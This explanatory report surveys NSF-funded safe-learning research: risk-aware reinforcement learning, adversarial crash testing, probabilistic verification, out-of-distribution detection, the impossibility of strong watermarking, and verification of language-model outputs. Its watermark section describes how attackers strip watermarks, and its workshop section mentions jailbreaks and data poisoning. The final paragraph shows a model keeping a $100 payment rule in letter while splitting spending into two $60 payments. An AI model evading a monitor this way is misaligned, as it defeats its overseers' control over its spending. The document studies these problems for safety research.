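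The team also proved that *R*²/(α²(1 − γ)*e*²) + 1 cost values are enough to keep the lowest achievable CVaR within *e* of its true value, where *R* is the range of costs and γ is the discount factor. For costs from 0 to 200, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and *e* = 10, the formula gives about 800,000 values. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but halving α, the share of outcomes one cares about, quadruples the number the formula gives.

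The published test uses a three-by-three grid with a cliff between start and goal. Each step costs 10. A fall costs 30 and sends the agent back to the start. The short route takes four steps and crosses a slippery square where the agent falls with probability 0.2, and the safe route takes six steps and always costs 60. Ignoring discounting, the short route costs about 50 on average but at least 100 in its worst tenth, so minimizing the average should favor the short route and minimizing the worst tenth should favor the safe one. As expected, the agent learned the safe route with α = 0.1, while its costs varied widely with α = 1. The algorithm also needed about a quarter as many trial runs as an older method that estimates the gradient by sampling, but took slightly more computing time.

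The convergence proof covers a version of the algorithm that knows the probabilities of moving between squares, but the experiments used a version that estimates costs from experience. In its 2025 slides, the team distinguishes the safety of the final policy from safety during learning and safety when the environment differs from the model. The cliff experiment addresses only the safety of the final policy, and the agent could fall while it learned. Researchers at Arizona State have built a drone with foldable arms that squeezes through gaps and estimates contact forces. The slides list combining the drone with distributional reinforcement learning as a next step.

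### SpecsRL: showing a robot the stages of a task

CVaR helps only if the costs describe the task properly, and such costs are hard to write for long tasks. A robot rewarded only when one block sits on another may never find the solution by chance. Pennsylvania's project, SpecsRL, starts from a logical specification. The team plans to train a policy from it, intervene while the robot runs, and test for safety.

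*Illustrated Landmark Graphs for Long-Horizon Policy Learning* (Watson, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) covers the specification and the training. In the graph, a landmark is a set of situations, such as "the gripper holds block A", and an arrow between two landmarks is a smaller task. For stacking two blocks in either order, the graph runs from the start to "grasp A" or "grasp B", and from either of these to "stacked". The teacher supplies a few examples of what the robot's sensors would register at a landmark instead of defining it in code.

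Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The algorithm picks an arrow and asks the teacher for examples of the landmark at its end.
2. The robot practises reaching situations that resemble the examples. A neural network estimates how likely each action is to lead to one, and this estimate replaces a hand-written reward.
3. The robot tries the whole sequence up to that landmark several times, and the teacher answers yes or no after each attempt.
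4. The algorithm uses the answers to decide which path to extend.

The weight of a path is the negative logarithm of its success rate, so the path with the lowest weight is the most likely to succeed. If the robot grasps a block 90 per cent of the time and then stacks it in 80 per cent of those cases, the path succeeds 72 per cent of the time.

Watson and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on a robot arm and on mazes, with five training runs per task. They compared it with an algorithm given 1,000 examples of the finished task, imitation learning from 1,000 full demonstrations, and reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards for each stage.

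| Task | Landmark graph | Final examples | Demonstrations | Staged rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack block A on B | 97.5% | 39.2% | 28% | about 1% |
| 3×3 maze | 100% | 60% | 91% | 100% |
| 5×5 maze | 100% | 20% | 68% | 0% |
| 7×7 maze | 99.5% | 0% | 68.9% | 0% |
| 7×7 maze, few landmarks | 0% | 0% | 68.9% | 0% |

Imitation was more competitive than the table suggests. A simpler network given only 100 demonstrations solved the two smaller mazes about 99 per cent of the time. In the last row, the teacher placed the landmarks too far apart and the robot learned nothing useful. Watson and colleagues advise teachers to use too many landmarks rather than too few, although in a 4×4 maze a finer graph took about seven times as many training steps as a coarse one.

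In one experiment, the team simulated a camera view in which block A hid block B, and gave the robot a graph with both stacking orders. In all five runs the robot learned to pick up A first, and it succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time. When the graph forced it to start with the hidden block, the success rate fell to 14.7 per cent. A teacher who doesn't know what a robot can see could therefore list the options and let the robot learn which one works.

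The "human" teacher in these experiments was a script that never made a mistake. In the experiment with the hidden block, it answered an average of 360 questions per run, help that the rival methods did not get. The examples were numerical readings of the state of the arm and blocks, although the project is meant for robots that learn from vision. The team tried to replace the teacher's answers with a trained classifier, but found that often no threshold reliably separated success from failure, even with hundreds of labelled successes.

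A more basic gap for safety is that, by definition, a robot satisfies a landmark graph if it reaches a final landmark, whatever it does on the way. A robot that knocks a glass off the table and then stacks the blocks still meets the specification. In February 2025, Jayaraman listed safety constraints, live intervention, stress testing and real robots as future work in *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners*. Safety constraints should fit the approach fairly naturally, since the graphs borrow from temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always, eventually or next. But the results published in March 2025 concern completing long tasks and are not yet evidence of safety.

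### CRASH: training cars to cause accidents

Virginia's project is entirely about stress testing, which SpecsRL left for later. Kulkarni and colleagues simulate two cars on a two-lane highway. The planner being tested drives one car normally, and the other car is an adversary that learns to hit the first. The adversary starts in one of eight positions around its target. It uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each available action.

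Rewarding the adversary only for collisions worked when it always started behind its target, because it quickly learned to speed up and ram the other car. When it could start from any of the eight positions, it learned much more slowly because it rarely hit anything by chance. The team therefore added smaller rewards for closing in, based on the time to collision along and across the road. After ten training trials, the adversaries hit a rule-based planner in 97 per cent of episodes on average, and a planner trained by reinforcement learning in 90 per cent.

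The team then retrained the learned planner, a process they call safety hardening. In each of five cycles, they froze the adversary and trained the planner to avoid it, then froze the planner and trained a new adversary. They compared three ways of choosing opponents during training.

| Opponents in training | Mean crash rate before | After five cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest | 60% | 52% |
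| All so far, equally often | 64% | 38% |
| All so far, stronger ones more often | 56% | 58% |

Each rate is an average over the five adversaries that the same method produced, so the opponents differ from row to row. Training against all earlier adversaries equally was the only method with a large improvement. It lowered the crash rate by 26 percentage points, or about 41 per cent, although Kulkarni and colleagues call this a 26 per cent reduction.

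When trained against only the newest adversary, the planner lost its ability to avoid earlier ones. The final planner crashed in 20 per cent of episodes against the latest adversary, but in 58 to 62 per cent against each of the four earlier ones. Every new adversary also exposed new weaknesses, with crash rates of 67 to 87 per cent against the planner it had been trained to hit. The 38 per cent in the table may be optimistic, because that planner had trained against all five of the adversaries in its test. A harder test would be to train a new adversary against the finished planner alone.

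None of these rates predicts how often a car would crash on a real road. Real drivers rarely try to cause a collision, and the simulated planner received the exact position and speed of the other car instead of relying on sensors that could be wrong. The scoring also doesn't account for fault. If a car speeds up and rams another from behind, even a good planner may be unable to prevent the crash, but the episode still counts as a failure. Kulkarni and colleagues intend to reward collisions in which the self-driving car is clearly to blame, which seems to me the most important change they could make. They also plan to add more cars and more complicated roads. The crash rates alone don't show whether the hardened planner still drives sensibly in ordinary traffic, where too much caution also causes problems.

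The *CRASH* paper does not acknowledge the award, so only the shared title and Behl's talk in the ASSET Center programme connect the two.

### ProbStar temporal logic

Nebraska and Augusta's project aims to account for every case at once. According to the abstract published by Augusta University, it is meant to produce both yes-or-no verdicts and numerical measures of safety, based on a new specification language called probabilistic star temporal logic.

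A probabilistic star, or ProbStar, is a set of possible states with a probability attached. Each state has the form *c* + *V*α, where *c* is a central state, the columns of *V* are directions in which the state can vary, and α is a list of normally distributed random numbers that must satisfy linear limits *C*α ≤ *d*. (This α is unrelated to the α in CVaR.) Suppose the gap between two cars will be 30 + 2α metres, where α is a standard normal variable cut off at −3 and 3, and the requirement is a gap of at least 26 metres. The gap is too small whenever α is below −2. A yes-or-no check shows that the system can violate the requirement, and the ProbStar calculation also gives the probability of a violation, about 2 per cent.

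A neural network complicates the calculation only moderately if it uses a piecewise linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear layer turns one ProbStar into another. At a ReLU, the verifier splits the set into one piece where the input is negative and one where it is positive, and adds the matching limit on α to each. Twenty such splits could produce about a million pieces. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, describes a software tool with an exact method that follows every piece, and a method that needs less computation because it discards pieces below a chosen probability and reports lower and upper bounds.

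The temporal logic extends this to requirements over time. The tool computes the reachable states at each time step and rewrites the requirement as a list of alternative ways to satisfy it. Each alternative is a set of limits on the same random numbers, so the tool can calculate its probability. Because the alternatives may overlap, the total probability for two of them is P(*S*₁) + P(*S*₂) − P(*S*₁ and *S*₂). For *n* alternatives, the exact formula has up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms, over a million for *n* = 20.

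*ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) applied this to a learned cruise control that follows another car. The safe distance in metres is 10 plus 1.4 times the car's speed in m/s, or 52 m at 30 m/s. The formula describes a dangerous event in which the gap falls to the safe distance or less and stays there for the next five steps.

| Time steps considered | Probability of the event |
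|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 to 3.41 in a billion |
| 20 | 1.902% to 1.907% |
| 30 | 1.21% to 1.25% |

The probability jumps between 10 and 20 steps, so a check that stopped at 10 would have made the controller look almost perfect. But the last two rows cannot both be right if the starting conditions were the same. An event that happens within 20 steps has also happened within 30, so its probability can't fall as the period grows. Tran does not explain the drop, and until someone does, the narrow ranges should not give readers much confidence in the figures.

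The method is also limited in scale and scope. In *StarV*, the temporal checks focus on feedforward networks, which have no memory of earlier inputs. These networks control machines whose motion follows linear equations, and the checks cover a fixed number of discrete steps. A real car's motion is not linear, especially when it skids. Size alone is not always the obstacle, since Tran and colleagues report temporal checks on nine large linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions. Their tool can also verify a large image-recognition network when up to 3,000 pixels change, but this yes-or-no result is about single images and does not carry over to driving.

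The project's plans include experiments with F1Tenth vehicles, which are small self-driving race cars. When *StarV* was written, Tran and colleagues had done some work on building vehicle models from live sensor data but had not fully integrated it into the tool.

### What a convergence proof, a stress test and a verification result establish

Yu and colleagues' theorem gives engineers a reason to expect that the training procedure will converge, which is useful when a run is expensive. But it applies equally to runs that produce good policies and runs that produce bad ones, so someone still has to examine the resulting policy.

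A stress test examines a particular policy, and when it produces a crash, engineers can replay it and look for the cause. A low crash rate is much weaker evidence, because it depends on the adversary used in the test. Virginia's planner had a crash rate of 20 per cent against one adversary and about 60 per cent against the others.

Verification can support claims that are impractical to establish by testing. By the 3/*n* rule used for the pedestrian detector, it would take nearly 900 million simulated drives without a failure to show that a probability is below 3.4 in a billion. The calculation establishes this bound without any drives, but only for a car with linear motion and normally distributed uncertainty. If there is even a one in 10,000 chance that the real car behaves differently in a way that matters, that chance is far larger than the calculated risk, and 3.4 in a billion is a poor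 guide to the risk on the road.

Stress-testing a policy before verifying it would make sense, since one crash with a clear cause can save the effort of a proof. Researchers then have to use real vehicles to test the assumptions behind both methods, including the simulator's physics and the verifier's linear equations.

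## Detecting unfamiliar data and setting limits on generative models

The three remaining projects work on systems whose inputs are harder to describe than a car's speed or its distance from an obstacle. For example, nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask a chatbot. Wisconsin's team builds detectors for data unlike anything a model was trained on. Harvard's project and a joint project by UCLA and Illinois concern generative models, which produce text or images.

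### Why a classifier can be sure about something unfamiliar

An image classifier computes a score for each class in its training data. The softmax function converts these scores to percentages by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the classes are pedestrian, car and billboard, a photograph of a freight train might produce scores of 0, 0.5 and 4. Billboard then gets *e*⁴/(*e*⁰ + *e*^0.5 + *e*⁴), or about 95 per cent. The percentages always add up to 100, even when the image belongs to none of the classes, so the 95 per cent means only that billboard fits the image far better than pedestrian or car does.

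Training doesn't correct this, because every training image belongs to one of the known classes and nothing penalises a high score for a train. Requiring a minimum confidence helps surprisingly little. In tests on small photographs, a detector that relied on softmax confidence accepted about 80 per cent of unfamiliar images as familiar, as Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) report in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*

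A detector would do better if it could train on unfamiliar examples. Deployed systems encounter plenty of them, but mixed in with ordinary inputs and without labels. The Wisconsin method, Separate And Learn (SAL), sorts this mixture roughly and then trains a detector on the result:

1. Engineers train a classifier on labelled images and calculate the average gradient of its error. A gradient describes how the error would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights.
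2. They deploy the classifier and collect unlabelled inputs. For each input they treat the classifier's own prediction as the correct label, calculate the gradient, and subtract the average from step 1.
3. They find the one direction along which these differences are largest overall. An input's score is the square of its difference along that direction. Familiar inputs tend to score near zero, because the classifier already fits them.
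4. They set a threshold that, for example, 95 per cent of familiar inputs fall below. Anything above it becomes a candidate outlier.
5. They train a second classifier to distinguish the labelled images from the candidates. This is the detector.

The finished detector can work well even when the filter makes many mistakes. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of textures, the filter missed 30 per cent of them and wrongly selected 3.7 per cent of the familiar images. At those rates, if 1,000 of 10,000 collected images were unfamiliar, the filter would select about 700 unfamiliar images and 333 familiar ones, so about a third of its selections would be mistakes. The finished detector missed only 5.7 per cent of the textures.

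Du and colleagues also prove limits on the filter's errors. With probability at least 0.9, the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly picks out is at most

8β*R*/*T* + a multiple of (1/*T*)√(*d*/*n*) + a multiple of (1/*T*)√(*d*/((1 − π)*m*)).

Here *T* is the threshold, *d* the number of weights, *n* the number of labelled examples, *m* the number of unlabelled ones, and π the share of the unlabelled examples that are unfamiliar. *R* is the lowest average error the classifier could achieve on familiar data, and β limits how abruptly the gradient can change. Quadrupling both *n* and *m* halves the last two terms. The first term stays the same, but it is small if the network can learn the original task almost perfectly.

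The limit on missed outliers has a similar form but includes an extra term, which disappears only if the collected data differ enough from the familiar data. The guarantee is therefore weakest for inputs that closely resemble the training set. Another theorem shows that when the filter's errors are small and data are plentiful, the detector comes close to the best one of its type.

These theorems apply only when the number of labelled examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, and large networks often have far more weights than examples. The theorems explain why the filter works, but an engineer usually couldn't use them to calculate an error rate.

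The detection scores below are averages over five sets of unfamiliar images. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each detector's threshold accepts 95 per cent of familiar images.

| Method | Uses unlabelled data from deployment | Unfamiliar images wrongly accepted | Accuracy on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 79.9% | 76.0% |
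| ASH | No | 42.8% | 76.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 18.9% | 71.7% |
| WOODS | Yes | 7.8% | 75.2% |
| SAL | Yes | 1.9% | 73.7% |

Most of SAL's advantage over WOODS, the closest earlier method, comes from one set of photographs of places, of which SAL wrongly accepted 3.5 per cent and WOODS 29.6 per cent. SAL was slightly less accurate than the methods that used no deployment data because its classifier was trained on half as many labelled images.

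In each of these tests, one in ten of the unlabelled images was of the same unfamiliar type that the team then used to test the detector. The scores therefore show how well the detector works after it has been exposed to a new type of object for some time. They are much weaker evidence of how it would handle a first encounter, which may be the one that matters for a car. False alarms are also a problem, because a car that makes 36,000 detections an hour and rejects 5 per cent of familiar inputs would raise 1,800 unnecessary warnings an hour. To reduce them, engineers would have to either let the detector accept more inputs, including more unfamiliar ones, or combine evidence from many frames before the car acts.

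Li acknowledges NSF award 2331669 in the paper. No source identifies it as an SLES award, but its number is close to that of the Penn team's SLES award, 2331880, and the paper's subject matches NSF's summary of the Wisconsin project. SAL probably came from the Wisconsin project.

### How far multimodal models degrade

SAL evaluates one input at a time. In another part of the Wisconsin project, the team has studied how much the performance of foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) drops when the data change. At the 2025 investigators' meeting, Li and Zhu cited *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a study of multimodal language models, which give text answers to questions about images.

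The researchers started from mutual information, which measures how much an answer reveals about the question. A model that gives the same answer to everything has a mutual information of zero. The raw number isn't comparable across subjects, because good answers about medicine may draw on a narrower vocabulary than good answers about everyday photographs. The team therefore defined effective mutual information as

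*I*(question; model's answer) − *I*(question; reference answer).

Suppose a model scores 2.0 on everyday photographs and 1.0 on medical images, while the reference answers score 2.2 and 1.1. Subtracting the reference scores gives effective values of −0.2 and −0.1, so by this measure the model does no worse on the medical images, even though its original score on them was half as high.

The quantity the study bounds is the drop in effective mutual information between familiar and shifted data. In the simpler of two theorems, the drop is at most

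*H*(√*D*ᵢ + √*D*ₜ) + 8Δ^(1/4).

*D*ᵢ and *D*ₜ measure how far the images and the text have shifted, and each is zero if there is no shift. *H* is the largest combined uncertainty in the model's and the reference answers to any one question. Δ measures how much the model's answers as a whole differ from the reference answers on the two datasets. This version assumes that the correct answers to a given question and the relationship between images and text stay the same. A more general theorem adds terms for changes in either.

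The last term can make the bound very loose. If Δ is 0.01, the term is about 2.5, larger than either score in the medical example.

Oh and colleagues tested four open models, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, under 61 shifts. Thirty-four were artificial, such as blurred or frosted images and questions with typing errors. The other 27 combined more varied photographs with translations into six languages. Performance generally fell further as the shifts became more severe, and most when images and text changed together.

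The new measure broadly agreed with win rate, the share of answers that GPT-4, used as the judge, rated above the reference answers. For individual models, the rank correlation was 0.65 to 0.79 under artificial shifts and 0.46 to 0.72 under natural ones. The correlation between the measured drop and the theoretical bound was 0.75 under artificial shifts and 0.57 under natural ones, so the bound accounted for about a third of the variation in the drop across natural shifts (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

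A developer could use the bound to predict which of several new settings is likely to cause the most trouble. The bound would be a poor basis for approving a particular setting, partly because it concerns averages. It also covers only how relevant answers are to the questions. A relevant answer can be false or harmful, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out other qualities an assistant needs.

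### Harvard: strong watermarks are impossible

According to NSF, Harvard's project is to develop rigorous methods of deploying AI, with checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. The most prominent result presented for the project is a proof that one possible check, strong watermarking, cannot work. The ASSET Center programme lists Hanlin Zhang's talk on this result, "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking", among those by SLES investigators. The underlying paper is *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023).

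A watermark is a statistical signal that a model's developer adds to its output so that a detector can recognise it later. For example, a secret key could divide the vocabulary in half, and the model could choose words from one half slightly more often, which a reader without the key would not notice. An ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 from that half. A text with 140 would be 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million texts.

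A watermark is strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits.

The theorem depends on two main assumptions about the attacker, who wants to pass the output off as unmarked. The first is that the attacker can judge whether one response to a prompt is as good as another. The second is that the attacker can produce variations on a response that keep its quality often enough and range widely enough over the possible good responses.

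Under these assumptions, no watermark is strong. An efficient attacker can obtain an unmarked response at least as good as the original, without knowing the secret key or even which watermarking scheme the developer used. In the basic version of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the detector's false-positive rate, the probability that it flags a text the model didn't write. If ε is 10 per cent, the attacker's probability of success is about 45 per cent. Under stronger assumptions, it can come arbitrarily close to 1 − ε, which is 90 per cent in this example.

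The proof depends on the detector having a low false-positive rate. A university that checks 1,000 honest essays with a detector that is wrong 1 per cent of the time will accuse about ten innocent students, so a usable detector has to be wrong much less often. The watermark can then cover only a small fraction of all possible good essays. The attacker can replace the original with any unmarked essay that would earn the same grade, even if its meaning is different.

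This result depends on assumptions, and Zhang and colleagues don't prove that real text and images satisfy them. They argue that judging a response is usually no harder than writing one, and that attackers will find the assumptions easier to meet as models improve. When a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, the attacker has no variations to use, but the developer has no room to add a watermark either. The team also removed three text watermarks and two image watermarks in experiments, with only slight losses of quality as measured by GPT-4.

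Weak watermarks still have uses. Developers can use them to keep AI-generated text out of future training data, or to trace an exact copy of an image to the model that made it. They also make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, which may deter a student in a hurry. Zhang and colleagues accept these uses and conclude only that weak watermarks won't stop a determined attacker.

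For the project's stated aim, the theorem is useful mainly as a warning that regulators and developers can't rely on watermarks as a fail-safe against deliberate deception. It doesn't supply an alternative, and it concerns what people do with a model's output, whereas NSF promised in its summary assurance that the model itself would keep to its intended behaviour. No such positive guarantee is confirmed as a product of the award. The theorem's subject also fits awkwardly with NSF's exclusion of research on defences against adversaries. The paper first appeared in November 2023, within weeks of NSF's announcement, so the award probably paid for little of the original work.

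### UCLA and Illinois: verifying a sequence

To verify a single prediction, engineers choose a set of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and prove that the classifier gives the same answer for the whole set. Verifiers usually do this by calculating upper and lower limits on the values in each layer of the network. The proof is complete if the lower limit on the correct class's lead over every other class is above zero.

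The limits are often too loose at first, and splitting the range of inputs can tighten them. Suppose a network's lead is *x*² − *x* + 0.9 for an input *x* between 0 and 1. Taken separately, *x*² is at least 0 and −*x* is at least −1, so the lower limit is −0.1 and the proof fails. For *x* between 0 and 0.5, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.4, and for *x* between 0.5 and 1 it gives 0.15. Both limits are positive, so the lead is positive throughout. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends this approach from ReLU to other functions and to operations that combine several inputs.

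Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain many such operations. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues, including Cho-Jui Hsieh, explain that these networks are hard to verify because they combine quantities that can all vary at once, and because each word's position affects the calculations for the others. The team developed the first method for verifying transformers' robustness and applied it to classifying the sentiment of a text. That work predates the SLES award and still concerned one prediction per input.

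A language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. The model also usually chooses at random among likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time. Verification therefore has to establish the probability that the complete output meets a requirement, such as containing no email address. Small risks add up over a long answer. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of meeting the requirement, given that the earlier steps did, the chance that all 500 steps of an answer meet it is about 61 per cent.

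For one prompt, a verifier can guarantee limits on the probability that an output meets a requirement, even if it has not examined every output. Suppose it has examined outputs with a combined probability of 90 per cent, of which 85 percentage points meet the requirement and 5 violate it. The unexamined outputs might all meet the requirement or all violate it, so the true probability of meeting it is between 85 and 95 per cent. Long and varied answers make this harder, because their probability is spread over many sequences. A guarantee for every prompt in a set is harder still, since the probabilities change with the prompt.

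The UCLA and Illinois project aims to verify and enforce such requirements. NSF's summary includes preventing bias and aligning systems with human values, which are much harder to define than the absence of an email address. Hsieh's talk at the 2025 meeting covered the "formal and empirical robustness" of sequential generative models, but no measured result is confirmed as a product of the award. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) is the nearest candidate. In it, Huan Zhang of Illinois acknowledges NSF grant 2331967. The grant's number is in the same range as those of other first-round awards, so it may be the Illinois half of this project. Judging by its title, the paper concerns neural network verification in general, and it would not show that the team can verify a chatbot's answers.

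### The 2025 meeting and the choice of what to study

The SLES investigators met at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025 for a one-day workshop. The organisers also intended it to broaden the programme's scope. Ten of the eleven first-round projects, all but Princeton's, have a matching talk on the ASSET Center's schedule for the workshop. Nine of the 21 short talks, including one on editing models and one on the long-term safety of "human-AI ecosystems", match none of the first-round projects, so they are not evidence of what the first awards covered.

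According to *Science of Safe AI*, the report of the meeting, most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (machines in which software controls physical processes). The organisers therefore also invited many outside researchers in machine-learning theory and natural language processing, to cover better guarantees at the design stage and the factual accuracy and reasoning of foundation models.

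One of the four working groups discussed attacks and defences, a subject NSF had largely excluded from the original call. Its members covered poisoned training data and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They considered these threats understudied for robots and for models that operate other software.

NSF's reasons for creating the programme support the view that the first round paid too little attention to large general-purpose models. Its announcement justified the programme by the rapid growth of AI systems in size and capability, and named generative AI as part of its scope. Open Philanthropy contributed money because it was concerned about advanced AI. Only two of the eleven projects centre on generative models, along with part of a third at Wisconsin. Researchers cannot simply apply the results on robots to chatbots, because a safety tube depends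 on positions, speeds and braking distances, which have no obvious equivalent in a conversation. *Science of Safe AI* says that companies give safety less priority because it is hard to make money from it, which strengthens the case for public funding wherever companies are deploying models fastest.

The argument for starting with machines is that a proof needs a precise requirement. One example from the meeting was "The quadrotor does not hit the ceiling", which an engineer can measure and a verifier can check. Participants also defined safety as "avoiding harm", but nobody can prove that a system avoids harm until someone specifies which outcomes count as harm. For chatbots and systems that advise doctors, that depends heavily on the context. The working group on attacks also found strong formal bounds difficult to achieve for large language models in practice. With about $11 million to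 spend, NSF could reasonably expect more usable guarantees from research on robots.

This is a better argument for including robots than for leaving language models to a small minority of projects. Difficulty is also a reason to start early, and some requirements for language models are already precise. If a model can operate a payment system, a monitor can enforce a rule such as "no payment above $100 without approval", much as a safety monitor enforces a braking distance. *Science of Safe AI* raises the question of whether and how such actions can be guaranteed to be safe. For example, a model could comply with the payment rule but still spend more than $100 without approval by making two payments of $60.
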